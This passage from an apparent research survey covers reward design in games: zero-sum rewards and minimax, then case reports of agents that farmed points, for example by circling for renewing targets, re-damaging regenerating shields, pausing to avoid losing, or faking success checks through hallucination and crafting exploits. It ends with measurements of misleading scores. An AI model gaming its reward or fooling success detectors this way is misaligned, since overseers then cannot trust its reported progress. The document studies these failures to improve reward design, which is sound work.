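The argument could be tested when football leagues raised the reward for a win from two points to three. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, 2005) compared teams' league play with the same teams' play in a competition that kept its old incentives. The teams attacked more, as the leagues had hoped, but they also sabotaged more, and the number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead added defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. *The effect of incentives on sabotage* (del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons, 2010) also found support for Lazear's argument after the Spanish league changed its rule.

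Under the old rule, a match always distributed two points, both to the winner or one to each team in a draw. Subtracting one point from each team's reward would have made the match zero-sum without changing anyone's strategy. Under the new rule, a match distributes three points if a team wins and two if it is a draw, so it is general-sum. Sabotage therefore increased as the match became less zero-sum. In Lazear's argument, what matters is the larger gap between winning and losing.

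### The guarantee in two-player games

Two-player zero-sum rewards have a mathematical advantage that can justify giving up mutual gain. Suppose an attacker chooses between a north gate and a south gate, and a defender can guard only one. The attacker gains 2 at an unguarded north gate, 1 at an unguarded south gate, and 0 at a guarded gate. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

If the defender guards the north gate with probability p, an attack there earns 2(1 − p) on average, and an attack on the south gate earns p. These are equal when p = 2/3, so the attacker then averages 2/3 whichever gate it picks. An attacker that goes north one time in three also averages 2/3, whichever gate the defender guards. So the attacker can guarantee an average of 2/3, and the defender can prevent it from averaging more.

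John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a number, called its minimax value. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, write the theorem as

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = V

Here x and y are the probabilities with which the two players choose their actions, A is the table of payoffs to the first player, and xᵀAy is that player's average payoff. The left expression is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee, and the middle expression is the lowest average payoff the second player can hold the first player to.

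The strategies that achieve these guarantees are also the equilibrium strategies, and strategies from different equilibria can be paired without changing the payoff. If a game has two equilibria, the first player's strategy from one guarantees it at least V, and the second player's strategy from the other holds it to at most V, so the payoff is exactly V. An agent that has learned one equilibrium therefore doesn't need to know which one its opponent has learned.

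In general-sum games, a player can do badly if its opponent plays a strategy from a different equilibrium. In the farming game at α = 0, a player who farms, as in one equilibrium, may meet a player who fights, as in the other. The farmer then earns 0, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 by fighting.

The guarantee holds on average, so an equilibrium player can still lose any particular game. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, explain that when a game favors one side, a player can be sure of at least breaking even if it takes each side equally often. An equilibrium strategy may also fail to take full advantage of a weak opponent. If a defender always guards the north gate, an attacker earns 1 by always going south but only 2/3 by playing the equilibrium mixture.

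Researchers use the guarantee to measure how safe a trained agent is. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a set of fighting games for testing agents, defines a policy's exploitability as the best possible opponent's gain against it minus that opponent's minimax value. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero.

### Three or more players

A designer can make rewards zero-sum for any number of players by giving each player its own reward minus the others' average. *Nash equilibrium in asymmetric multi-players zero-sum game with two strategic variables* (2018) analyses four competing firms in this way. With more than two players, however, zero-sum rewards do not necessarily provide the guarantee that they do with two.

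Ganzfried and colleagues explain this by adding a third player to an arbitrary two-player general-sum game. The third player has no choices and receives minus the total of the other two rewards. In the farming game, this spectator would get −8 when both players farm and −2 when both fight. The game is now zero-sum, but the two active players face the same choices as before and can still end up with strategies from different equilibria. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) concludes that adding players is essentially the same as dropping the zero-sum condition.

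Three players can also form alliances, a difficulty that *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) traces back to von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Hughes and colleagues illustrate it with a game called Matching, in which three players each choose one of two actions. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3. If one chooses differently, that player gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. The total is always 1, so subtracting 1/3 from each reward would make the game zero-sum.

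A player choosing at random can guarantee itself an average of only 1/6, half of an equal share, because two allies who always match each other will leave it out half the time. In a two-player zero-sum game with identical roles, by contrast, each player can guarantee an equal share.

Hughes and colleagues then fixed one player's action and let the other two learn. The learners would have done best by both choosing the opposite action, for a reward of 1/2 each. Unless they started out doing this, they both learned to copy the fixed player and received 1/3 each, because a learner that switched alone would get nothing. In another game, Odd One Out, a player wins everything by being the only one to differ. The two learners could have averaged 3/8 each by matching the fixed player three quarters of the time, but they tended towards never matching it, which gave that player the whole reward. In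 a random sample of 1,000 symmetric three-player games with two actions, 54% contained an alliance problem of this general kind.

A player with several opponents must also choose whom to attack. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that players usually sabotage their most capable rival, and that in experiments with three-person contests, players who led at the start of the final round were sabotaged more. A strong player may therefore have reason to avoid an early lead.

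Equilibrium strategies can still work well without the guarantee. Ganzfried and colleagues tested one in a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very small card game, against ten agents that students had written for a class. It earned more than any of them. The result is encouraging for that game, though there were few opponents and they may not have been designed to exploit the strategy's weaknesses.

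### When competition rewards defence

Relative rewards make farmers fight in the farming game, but they have the opposite effect in a different game. Suppose two armies can each charge or hold their position, and each side's reward is the number of enemy soldiers it kills. If one charges and the other holds, the charging army kills 3 soldiers and loses 4. If both charge, each kills 5, and if both hold, nobody dies.

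At α = 0, charging is always better, because it earns 3 instead of 0 against an army that holds and 5 instead of 4 against one that charges. Holding is always better when α is above 0.75. At α = 1, for example, holding earns 0 instead of 3 − 4 = −1 against an army that holds, and 4 − 3 = 1 instead of 5 − 5 = 0 against one that charges. If aggressiveness is measured by how often an army charges, making the rewards zero-sum lowers it from 100% to 0%.

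In both games, the subtraction removes the benefit of an outcome that rewarded both sides. The farmers benefited from peace, and the armies from a battle in which each collected 5 kills. An agent that subtracts its own losses no longer gains from such a battle.

Fighting games allow a similar adjustment. One of the rewards available in FightLadder is a weighted sum of the damage an agent deals and the damage it receives, plus a bonus for winning. Li and colleagues note that the weights control how aggressive the agent is. If damage dealt counts twice as much as damage received, two fighters who do equal damage to each other both gain reward. With equal weights, the damage reward is zero-sum and the same exchange gains them nothing.

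The most passive winning strategy may be to miss on purpose in a truel, a three-way duel in which the last survivor takes the prize. Suppose Alice hits one time in three, Bob two times in three and Charles every time, and they fire in that order. Bob and Charles aim at each other because each sees the other as the greater threat. Alice survives about 31% of the time if she starts by shooting at Charles, but about 40% if she fires into the air, because one of the others will probably soon be dead and she'll have the first shot at whoever is left. *Quantum two and three person duels* points out that this paradox is clearest when all three are perfect shots, since anyone who kills one opponent gives the other a free shot. *Distribution of winners in truel games* finds that, at other skill levels, the weakest player should sometimes shoot at the strongest instead.

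Zero-sum rewards make an opponent's loss worth as much to an agent as its own gain. They don't cause aggression in general, because an agent will attack more only if attacking is a good way to raise its score relative to its opponent's. The agents that learned attacking shots did so in Pong, where each side scores by getting the ball past the other.

### A zero-sum proxy is still a proxy

Suppose an agent's reward in the strategy game is its own kills minus the enemy's. It destroys 12 units and loses 5, but while its army is chasing stragglers, a few enemy soldiers burn down its base. The agent's reward is +7 and its opponent's is −7. Under the victory reward, the agent would get −1 and the opponent +1. Both reward schemes are zero-sum, but they rank the two players in opposite order.

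Another agent might kill 5 units, lose 8 and destroy the enemy base, for a reward of −3. The proxy ranks this winner below the loser with 12 kills, so it is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term. No choice of α corrects the ranking, because 12 − 5α is greater than 5 − 8α for every α from 0 to 1.

The minimax guarantee doesn't help either, since it applies only to the reward the players receive. An equilibrium policy for this reward ensures that, with equal starting positions, no opponent can outkill the agent on average, but it may still leave the base undefended. Self-play could hide this weakness, because an opponent trained on the same reward has no particular reason to attack the base. A tester who measured exploitability in kills would also miss it.

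Damage difference is a better proxy in a fighting game, where a fighter loses by running out of health, but even there it can favour the wrong policy. Suppose an agent wins six rounds out of ten by 10 points of health and loses the other four by 100. Its total damage difference is 60 − 400 = −340, although it wins more often than it loses. Adding a reward for each win and an equal penalty for each loss would make the total positive only if each were larger than 170 points.

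A designer can safely use the kill difference by keeping the victory reward and turning the difference into a potential, as in the previous section. Subtracting the enemy's kills causes no problem because the difference between two potentials is itself a potential.

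## Case reports: agents that collected points instead of winning

The theory explains how a proxy can favour the wrong policy, but not whether trained agents find such policies in real games. Much of the evidence that they do comes from case reports, in which researchers trained an agent on score or damage, watched it play, and saw that it neglected the goal of the game. These reports show that the failure occurs and how. They cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs, because researchers choose striking cases and seldom write up an agent that trained on score and played sensibly.

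Agents in these reports repeatedly collected rewards that reappeared, exploited reward functions that counted gains but not the matching losses, avoided an event that would have stopped further rewards, or made the program that detected success register a success that hadn't happened. Some cases fit more than one description.

### Rewards that renew themselves

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circle so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players without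 needing to finish the race.

OpenAI adds that the agent could not earn as many points by completing the course normally as by circling in the lagoon. So it had learned a policy that was better under its reward, like the agent in the earlier loop calculation. Dharna and colleagues point out that the course layout also contributed, since the agent would probably not have gone in circles on a course without a lagoon or with its targets arranged differently. OpenAI suggested several fixes, including imitating human players and using ratings from human observers, but did not report testing any of them on CoastRunners.

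A developer named Whidden had a similar problem with the role-playing game Pokémon Red, in an account that Dharna and colleagues quote. The game's main rewards can be tens of thousands of actions apart, so Whidden rewarded the agent for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent soon left the first building but stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden then required screens to differ more from earlier ones to earn the reward, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

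In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found renewable rewards in two Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, which makes hundreds of randomly altered copies of a neural network, plays a game with each, and adjusts the network's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where enemies enter the game and collected points for each new arrival, although it could not detect when the invincibility ran out.

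The other game was Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms. One agent completed the first level and then kept jumping in what looked like a random pattern. Because of a bug, the game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary methods, puts the previous best score at about 24,000. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games, so the trick was unreliable.

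### Gains counted without the matching losses

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit on one side. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, but the default shaped reward counts damage dealt and enemies killed, plus a bonus for victory.

Units of one StarCraft race, the Protoss, have shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls in the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues that when the agents could have finished off a Protoss unit, they learned to let its shields recover and then damage them again. The trained agents had found the healing loophole described in the theory of shaping.

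Samvelyan's recollection appeared seven years after the benchmark and gives no count of how often agents did this. But *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lightweight alternative to the benchmark, confirms that the reward had this gap. It explains that the benchmark's designers scaled the rewards so that a battle should yield at most 20, but the total can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. A total above 20 therefore means that agents were rewarded twice for some of the same damage. Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched the exploit. Since *SMAClite* came out after the benchmark and still describes totals above 20, the patch may not have removed the double reward from the standard version.

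Chrabaszcz and colleagues found similar behavior in a Q\*bert agent, separate from the one that used the bug. After scoring some points, it stopped trying to complete the level and waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life too, but no points, and the kill earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat the cycle.

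Losing lives can also be a sensible way to save time. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in rooms full of traps, losing a life doesn't reduce the score. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that one version of its agent sacrificed lives to get past hazards or to return quickly to the entrance of a room. This became a problem only because a bug in the research software stopped a player on its last life from moving on to the next level, and the agent often reached the treasure room with no lives to spare. To fix this, the researchers ended the game at the first death.

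The same fix can hurt performance elsewhere. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reports that an agent averaged 1,127 points on a randomised version of Montezuma's Revenge when training treated all its lives as one game, but only about 143 when losing a life counted as the end of a game.

### Avoiding an ending

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy published a program that played Nintendo games by searching for button presses that raised certain numbers in the console's memory. It selected numbers that had tended to rise in recordings of a person playing. Tetris has no final victory, and a game ends when the stack of blocks reaches the top. The program stacked the blocks badly, and when it was about to lose, it paused the game indefinitely, which prevented further gains but protected the ones it had made. Because the program searched ahead rather than learning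 from rewards, the case illustrates a flawed objective more than a flaw in training.

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player scores by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote, who chases the player throughout. On the first level, the player can easily survive by running away. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) describes agents that die there on purpose. Dying at the right moment lets the agent replay part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the second. The researchers trained an image classifier to block fatal moves, but in an early version the agent eventually found another way to die that the classifier missed.

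Road Runner differs from CoastRunners in that a more skilful agent might have moved on to the second level, which was less rewarding only because agents took a long time to master it. Saunders and colleagues call the habit a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes cannot improve, although a quite different policy would do better. Their discount factor of 0.99 probably contributed, since it reduces a reward 300 steps away to about 5% of its value.

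The largest case is NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. To win, a player has to go down through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that ranked programs by the number of games they won and broke ties by median score. No program won a game, so median score determined the ranking. The organisers concluded that many teams had pursued score "at the expense of progressing into the dungeon".

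Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents "learned" to camp on the early levels and kill monsters. The contest report supports a narrower claim, that some entries intentionally stayed on the top levels, and links this to the contest's rules. Programs had to play every type of character, including weak ones, and a team could raise its median only by improving its worse games. Staying near the surface protected weak characters from dangerous monsters, but it probably also led many to starve, because a character that doesn't explore runs out of food.

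Learning was not necessarily involved either. The top three entries overall were hand-written programs. The best entry in the neural-network track appears to have stayed on the first level, but its network controlled only the fighting, while hand-written rules handled exploration. In that entry, at least, people seem to have chosen to camp for the same reason an agent might, because it raised the score by which they were judged.

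Training on the NetHack score can also have the opposite effect. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) explains that early in play the score depends mainly on killing monsters and descending levels. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues trained an agent on score alone, and it hurried down the dungeon before it was strong enough to survive at that depth. One likely reason for the difference is that this training maximised the average score, which a few deep runs can raise, while the contest used the median.

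### Detectors that can be fooled

Klissarov and colleagues tested a different source of reward, a language model's preferences. They showed the model pairs of messages from NetHack, such as a report that a door had opened, and asked which it preferred. They trained a reward function on the answers and reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared during a game, to discourage an agent from repeatedly seeking one kind of event. Trained only on this reward, the agent killed more monsters, lived longer and scored higher than one trained on the score itself.

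The researchers then added 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives between the fifth and ninth levels. The agent succeeded in about 30% of games, on a task where earlier methods had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But it almost never went below the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, killed it, and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking. If it survived long enough, the hallucination made the monster look like the Oracle. The software checked only how a nearby character appeared, so it recorded a success.

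An agent trained on the 50 points alone found neither this trick nor the Oracle. The first agent had learned the survival skills that the trick required from the language model's preferences. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model with nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. They also changed the task so that success during a hallucination did not count, and their method still performed well, though with a lower success rate.

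Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in the building game Minecraft. Researchers at OpenAI first trained a network to imitate people in online videos of the game, then rewarded it for obtaining useful items. If a player clicks on a recipe and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory even though the player has not made it. The reward function counted this as obtaining the item. The agent learned to collect rewards for crafting tables that it could not use, and so never made the pickaxe that requires a real table. A network trained further on the first few minutes of human games did not do this. The researchers think it was better at making the first tools, which led to larger rewards later.

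Rewarding victory also requires a way to detect it, and StarCraft agents exploited a flaw in one such method. Jakob Foerster recalls in the same collection that in the first experiments without shaped rewards, the agents' rewards were rising and the researchers thought they were learning to fight. The agents had actually learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, after which StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought well. The agents received the reward for the result regardless of who had commanded the army. The designers fixed this by changing the boundary rules so that the built-in player could no longer intervene.

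Dharna and colleagues say the agents did this after the designers patched the shield exploit. Foerster places it in the first experiments without shaped rewards, so the order is uncertain. The case is therefore weak evidence that fixing one loophole leads an agent to another.

Baker and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding one team for staying hidden and the other for finding the hiders. In an early version set on an endless plain, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the plain and penalized agents for leaving it. The agents developed barricades and other strategies the researchers had hoped for, but they also found errors in the simulated physics. Seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to reach the hiders' shelter, and hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls.

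### How often it happens

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* provides the closest thing to a count of games in which agents can collect points instead of winning. It sorts the roughly 60 Atari games on the main research platform by how hard they are to explore. Among the easier games, it marks those with a "score exploit", where simple exploration finds a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. It lists eight, including Road Runner and the fighting game Kung-Fu Master. Boxing, in which the player with more points wins, is not among them.

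The count of eight games is probably too low, because the harder games weren't checked for exploits. Q\*bert and Alien are in the harder group, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues later found agents farming points in each. The count also doesn't give the share of trained agents that end up exploiting the score, since it only covers games.

That share can vary a lot between training runs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three agents on Q\*bert with the same settings for their main comparison. After the full training time, the agents averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points, so at most one of them was using the million-point bug. In Pong, where points decide the winner, their best agent won all its test games 21–0. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and ran out of oxygen. This was bad play, since the agents had missed policies that would have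 scored far more. To show that an agent is exploiting its reward, a researcher therefore has to check both that it rarely wins and that it earns more reward this way than it would by playing properly.

### Were these plain design errors?

Several of these cases can fairly be attributed to designers' mistakes, since the agents did what they were rewarded for doing. In CoastRunners, a reward based on position along the track would have removed the incentive to circle. In StarCraft, the designers could have taken points back whenever shields recovered. In the Oracle task, one extra condition ruled out hallucinations.

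But these repairs are much easier to see afterwards. OpenAI had assumed that the CoastRunners score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and Foerster's colleagues took rising rewards as a sign of progress until they looked at the behaviour. Dharna and colleagues answer the objection by saying that experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions, and that a new reward function deserves distrust even after extensive testing.

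NetHack is a harder case because rewarding agents only for ascension, which wins the game, seems correct but does not work. Ascension is easy to detect, but Dharna and colleagues explain that it happens too rarely to give agents a usable signal. A winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps. The best program in the 2021 contest had a median score of 5,300, which Hambro and colleagues place just above a beginner's, while human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million.

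Potential-based shaping can guide early learning, but it does not fully solve this problem. It leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so an agent that never ascends has no lasting reason to prefer losing on the tenth level to losing on the first. A reward that ranks defeats has to be based on something other than winning, and it may rank them badly.

The designers therefore needed a proxy, but they could choose which one. Score was a reasonable candidate because it generally rises with good play, but some experts ascend while deliberately keeping their score low. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests might track achievements along the way instead. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains on score, using the change in score at each step as the main NetHack reward. The paper also reports a separate measure of progress, based on records of human games, which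 can reveal when an agent's score is rising but the agent is getting no closer to winning.

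## Measurements: how well a current score predicts the outcome

A score can mislead an agent only if raising it sometimes leads to a worse result. Researchers can measure how often that happens by recording the scores partway through many games and checking how the games end. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight games, then tests what happens when agents train on the score in one of them, Freeciv.

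Freeciv is an open-source strategy game modelled on Civilization. Four players each lead a civilisation from its first settlers, founding cities, researching technologies, and negotiating or fighting with the others. A scoreboard shows each player's current score, which rises with citizens, technologies, wonders and culture.

### Counting scoreboard traps

Liu and colleagues saved 40 Freeciv games at every fifth turn, from turn 10 to turn 115 of 120. Freeciv's built-in computer players then played each saved position to the end eight times, with different random events each time. A position's outcome is the player's average final score over the eight replays, because luck affects how any single game ends.

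The next step was to compare pairs of positions from different games, at most ten turns apart. A pair counted only if the two outcomes differed by more than twice the statistical error in the averages. If the position with the higher current score had the lower outcome, the pair was a scoreboard trap. For example, one position might have 30 points now and average 41 at the end, while the other has 24 now and averages 52 at the end.

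In Freeciv, 26% of 57,846 pairs were traps under the main ruleset, and 27% were traps under an older one. Liu and colleagues applied the same method to seven other games, using the running count available in each.

| Game | Current score | Traps, all pairs | Highest rate in any tenth of the game | Rate in the last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% | 72% | 33% |
| Go, 9×9 board | Lead in area | 39% | 58% | 15% |
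| 2048 | Points | 31% | 73% | 19% |
| Freeciv, main ruleset | Scoreboard | 26% | 55% | 8% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% | 23% | 4% |
| Chess | Value of pieces | 16% | 21% | 2% |
| Catan | Visible victory points | 14% | 25% | 12% |
| Backgammon | Lead in distance left to move | 8% | 11% | 6% |

In Othello, choosing the position with more discs was a less accurate forecast than a random guess. Always choosing the position with fewer discs would have been right 68% of the time.

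The rates also depend on the skill of the players who finish the games. Most of these players were deliberately weak, and the Hearts players chose cards at random. A strong chess player turns an extra rook into a win more reliably than a weak one, so stronger players would probably produce different rates. The ranking of the games is therefore less certain than the finding that every game had traps.

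In Freeciv, the trap rate fell steadily from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last. The first figure comes only from positions at turn 10, the earliest that Liu and colleagues saved. One likely reason for the early traps is that settlers use up citizens, who count towards the score. Under the main rules, each group of settlers uses up two, so a player about to found a city can briefly have a lower score than one who is not expanding. Near the end, investments have little time to raise the score, and players already have most of their final score.

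The current score also predicted the final score less well in longer games. In a smaller test, the correlation between the two was 0.81 in 60-turn games, 0.53 in 70-turn games and 0.12 in 80-turn games, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. The trap rate rose from 30% to 54%. But the test had only ten games of each length, and the trap rate can't simply keep rising with game length, because it was 26% in the main test's 120-turn games. The replays' correlation with the real final score also dropped, from 0.98 to 0.58, so the current score became less predictive partly because longer games were harder to predict by any method.

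When games have different starts, a player on rich land may also be behind now and still finish ahead. Liu and colleagues therefore compared games that agents in training had played from the same saved start against the same opponents. They used pairs whose final scores differed by at least six points. Between turns 50 and 69, the player who was ahead finished behind in 22% of these pairs, compared with 4% of pairs from different starts. A good start raises both the current and the final score, so the current score was a much more reliable guide to the better start than to the better way of playing.

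### Language models as judges

An experienced player might spot a trap by considering more than the score. Liu and colleagues tested whether language models could do the same. They gave the models written descriptions of two positions and asked which would end better. The descriptions included every player's score and the evaluated player's gold, technologies, cities and units.

Five OpenAI models and one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose correctly in only 26 to 34% of trap pairs, where the higher score is always the wrong choice and guessing would give 50%. They were right on 77 to 82% of the other pairs, where the higher score is always the right choice. We would expect roughly these results from models that usually pick the higher score. Warning the OpenAI models that visible scores can mislead raised their results on traps to only 32 to 38%.

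On a mixture with 26% traps, GPT-6-astra, the best of the models on traps, would be right about 69% of the time. Always choosing the higher score would be right 74% of the time.

Some models did better on traps in familiar board games, though not always by judging positions well. In Othello, GPT-5.6-sol was right on 81% of trap pairs but 49% of the others. A model that had learned to discount a lead in discs, whether or not the lead mattered, would produce a similar pattern.

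Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,800 pairs of Freeciv positions with outcomes known from replays or from agents' own games. The resulting judge was right on 77.5% of trap pairs from new games and 88% of other pairs. Under the older ruleset, which was not in its training data, it was right on 59% of trap pairs, far above its 24% before training but not clearly better than GPT-6-astra's 49%.

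In a smaller comparison, two judges trained on the same 3,592 pairs, with answers from different sources. The judge trained on replayed outcomes reached 61% on traps, while the one trained on GPT-5.6-sol's answers reached 39%, not far above GPT-5.6-sol's own 33%. Rewards built from a language model's preferences, like those Klissarov and colleagues used in NetHack, can therefore pass the model's mistakes on to the agent.

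The judge had also learned to use more than the score. It still got 69% of traps right with every score hidden, compared with 11% when only the scores were visible.

### Turning the judge into a reward

The judge compares two positions, but an agent needs a number for each one. Liu and colleagues obtained one by comparing the agent's position with four reference positions from about the same turn, whose final scores they knew. Suppose those scores are 7, 15, 24 and 33. If the judge gives the agent's position, on average, a 50% chance of beating a reference, its value is halfway up the list, at 19.5. This value, Φ, forecasts the final score.

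Training then used changes in Φ as a form of potential-based shaping. For each decision, the training method calculates an advantage, which determines how much more or less likely the agent becomes to repeat it:

A = (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + λ(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + λ²(Φ₃ − Φ₂) + … + λⁿ(R − Φₙ)

Here Φ₀ is the forecast before the decision, Φ₁ to Φₙ are the later forecasts, R is the final score, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. If λ is 1, the later forecasts cancel and leave R − Φ₀, so the agent learns from the difference between the final score and the forecast made before the decision.

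Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.9. A rise in the forecast right after a decision then counts in full, while the result of a game that ends 50 decisions later has a weight of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The agent gets quick feedback, but the judge's errors no longer cancel out.

The agent was Qwen3-8B, another small language model. It trained on games with 20 turns left, then 40, then 80, and then on full games of 120 turns. Liu and colleagues compared three rewards: the final score alone, the current score throughout the game, and the judge's forecast. For the full games, they also tried starting each game with one of the first two rewards and switching to the judge's forecast around turn 35. After each training phase, they measured how much the agent's average final score had improved on 45 positions it had not trained on. The table gives averages over three training runs.

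| Reward | 20 turns left | 40 turns left | 80 turns left | 120 turns left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 |
| Current score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 |
| Current score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.21 |
| Final score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.15 |

The judge helped most with 80 turns left, where the agent trained with it gained 77% more than the agent trained on the final score and more than ten times as much as the one trained on the current score. It did better than both in all three runs. But each agent started this phase with what it had learned in the previous one, and the judge-trained agent had gained less than the final-score agent in the 40-turn phase, so it may have had more left to learn.

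In full games the judge did poorly by itself, probably because its forecasts barely distinguished early positions. Between turns 10 and 29, the rank correlation between its forecasts and final scores was only about 0.1, compared with 0.35 for the current score. Switching to the judge later avoided this weakness, but the resulting gains of 5.21 and 5.15 are only slightly above the 4.87 from the current score, and individual runs varied by far more than this difference.

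Three of the agents finished training almost level, averaging 23.3 points with the current-score reward, 23.2 with the final-score reward, and 23.4 with the final score followed by the judge. The agent trained only with the judge averaged 21.3, and its civilisation was destroyed in about 10% of games, compared with roughly 4% for the other three. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 7.4 and lost its civilisation in 30% of games. Training with any of these rewards therefore produced most of the improvement, and the choice among them made little difference to the final level of play.

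### Final score, progress and victory

The main limit of the Freeciv study is that the outcome it measures is also a score. A trap in this study is a case where the current score poorly predicts the score at turn 120. The study doesn't show how well either score predicts victory, and an agent trained on the final score is still trained on a proxy.

Civilization VI has six ways to win, including by score and by completing a series of space projects, so a player can lead on points and lose to a rival who finishes the projects first. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the game and treated the final score as a description of how a game went rather than a measure of strategic skill. Their agents won only 3 of 23 games, too few to rank the models by victories either. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in a separate Civilization V benchmark also called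 *CivBench*, dealt with the shortage of wins by training a model to estimate each player's chance of victory from the state of the game at every turn.

Another solution is to measure progress towards the ending. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) does this for 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which players type commands to explore and solve puzzles. These games award points, but their designers often meant the points to reward exploration or encourage people to play again. *The Witness*, for example, has as many as 30 endings. A player can finish *The Witness* or *Moonmist* without the maximum score. Instead of using points, *TextQuests* marks the puzzles and events required to finish each game and measures the share completed.

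Counting the necessary steps an agent completes can also distinguish between agents that never finish a game. Without hints, no model in *TextQuests* completed a game, but the models' average progress ranged from 5% to 38%.

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a set of games for testing language models, bases its NetHack measure on records of human play. It doesn't use the game's score because the score rewards activities such as collecting gold and identifying objects, and because winning games can end with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. Hambro and colleagues had already found contest entries that stayed near the surface to gain points.

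Paglieri and colleagues calculated the share of human players who went on to win after reaching each dungeon level, and did the same for each experience level, which reflects how much a character has developed. An agent's progress is the higher of the two percentages for the levels it reached. The start of the game counts as 0% and a win as 100%. The best model they tested, o1-preview, averaged 1.6%.

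Measures of activity need the same scrutiny as points. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,250 attempts by nine language models at six arcade-style games. Winning correlated at 0.21 with the share of an agent's steps that had a visible effect, −0.28 with the number of steps taken, and −0.18 with the distance moved. The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 8% of the variation in winning. The analysis left out the games' own points, so it doesn't show how well score predicts winning. In a separate test on 118 games, about 86% of GPT-4o-mini's steps in Bomberman had an effect, but it won none of its games.

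### Why a good predictor can be a bad reward

In the Freeciv experiment, the current score predicted the final ranking better than the judge's forecasts did in every part of the game. Between turns 50 and 69, for example, the ranking by current score had a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking by final score, compared with 0.54 to 0.60 for the judge's forecasts. Yet the current score was sometimes the worse reward. In the phase that begins at turn 40, with 80 turns left, training on it gained less than 1 point, while training on the judge gained almost 9.

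Part of the explanation is probably that prediction and training require different comparisons. A score can predict the outcome well by separating rich starts from poor ones, but an agent can't choose its start. A reward has to separate better decisions from worse ones in the same situation, and the current score often failed to do that.

Training also changes how the game is played, so a correlation measured in earlier games may not hold afterward. Suppose people play the strategy game with gold and soldiers, and spend most of their gold on soldiers. Those who dig 60 pieces win more often than those who dig 30 because they can afford larger armies, so gold predicts victory well. But an agent rewarded for gold may hoard it until time runs out instead of buying soldiers. Nobody in the original games played that way, so the correlation gives no reason to expect such an agent to win.

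Depth in NetHack can likewise be a poor guide to a character's strength. Human players who reach deep levels have usually developed their characters on the way. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a game in which Claude Opus 5.5 dug down to the eleventh level with a character still at experience level 1, and died with 576 points. On the BALROG measure, this game would earn as much credit for depth as one in which a well-developed character reached the same level. Claude had not been trained on that measure, but an agent trained on it could learn to dig as fast as possible.

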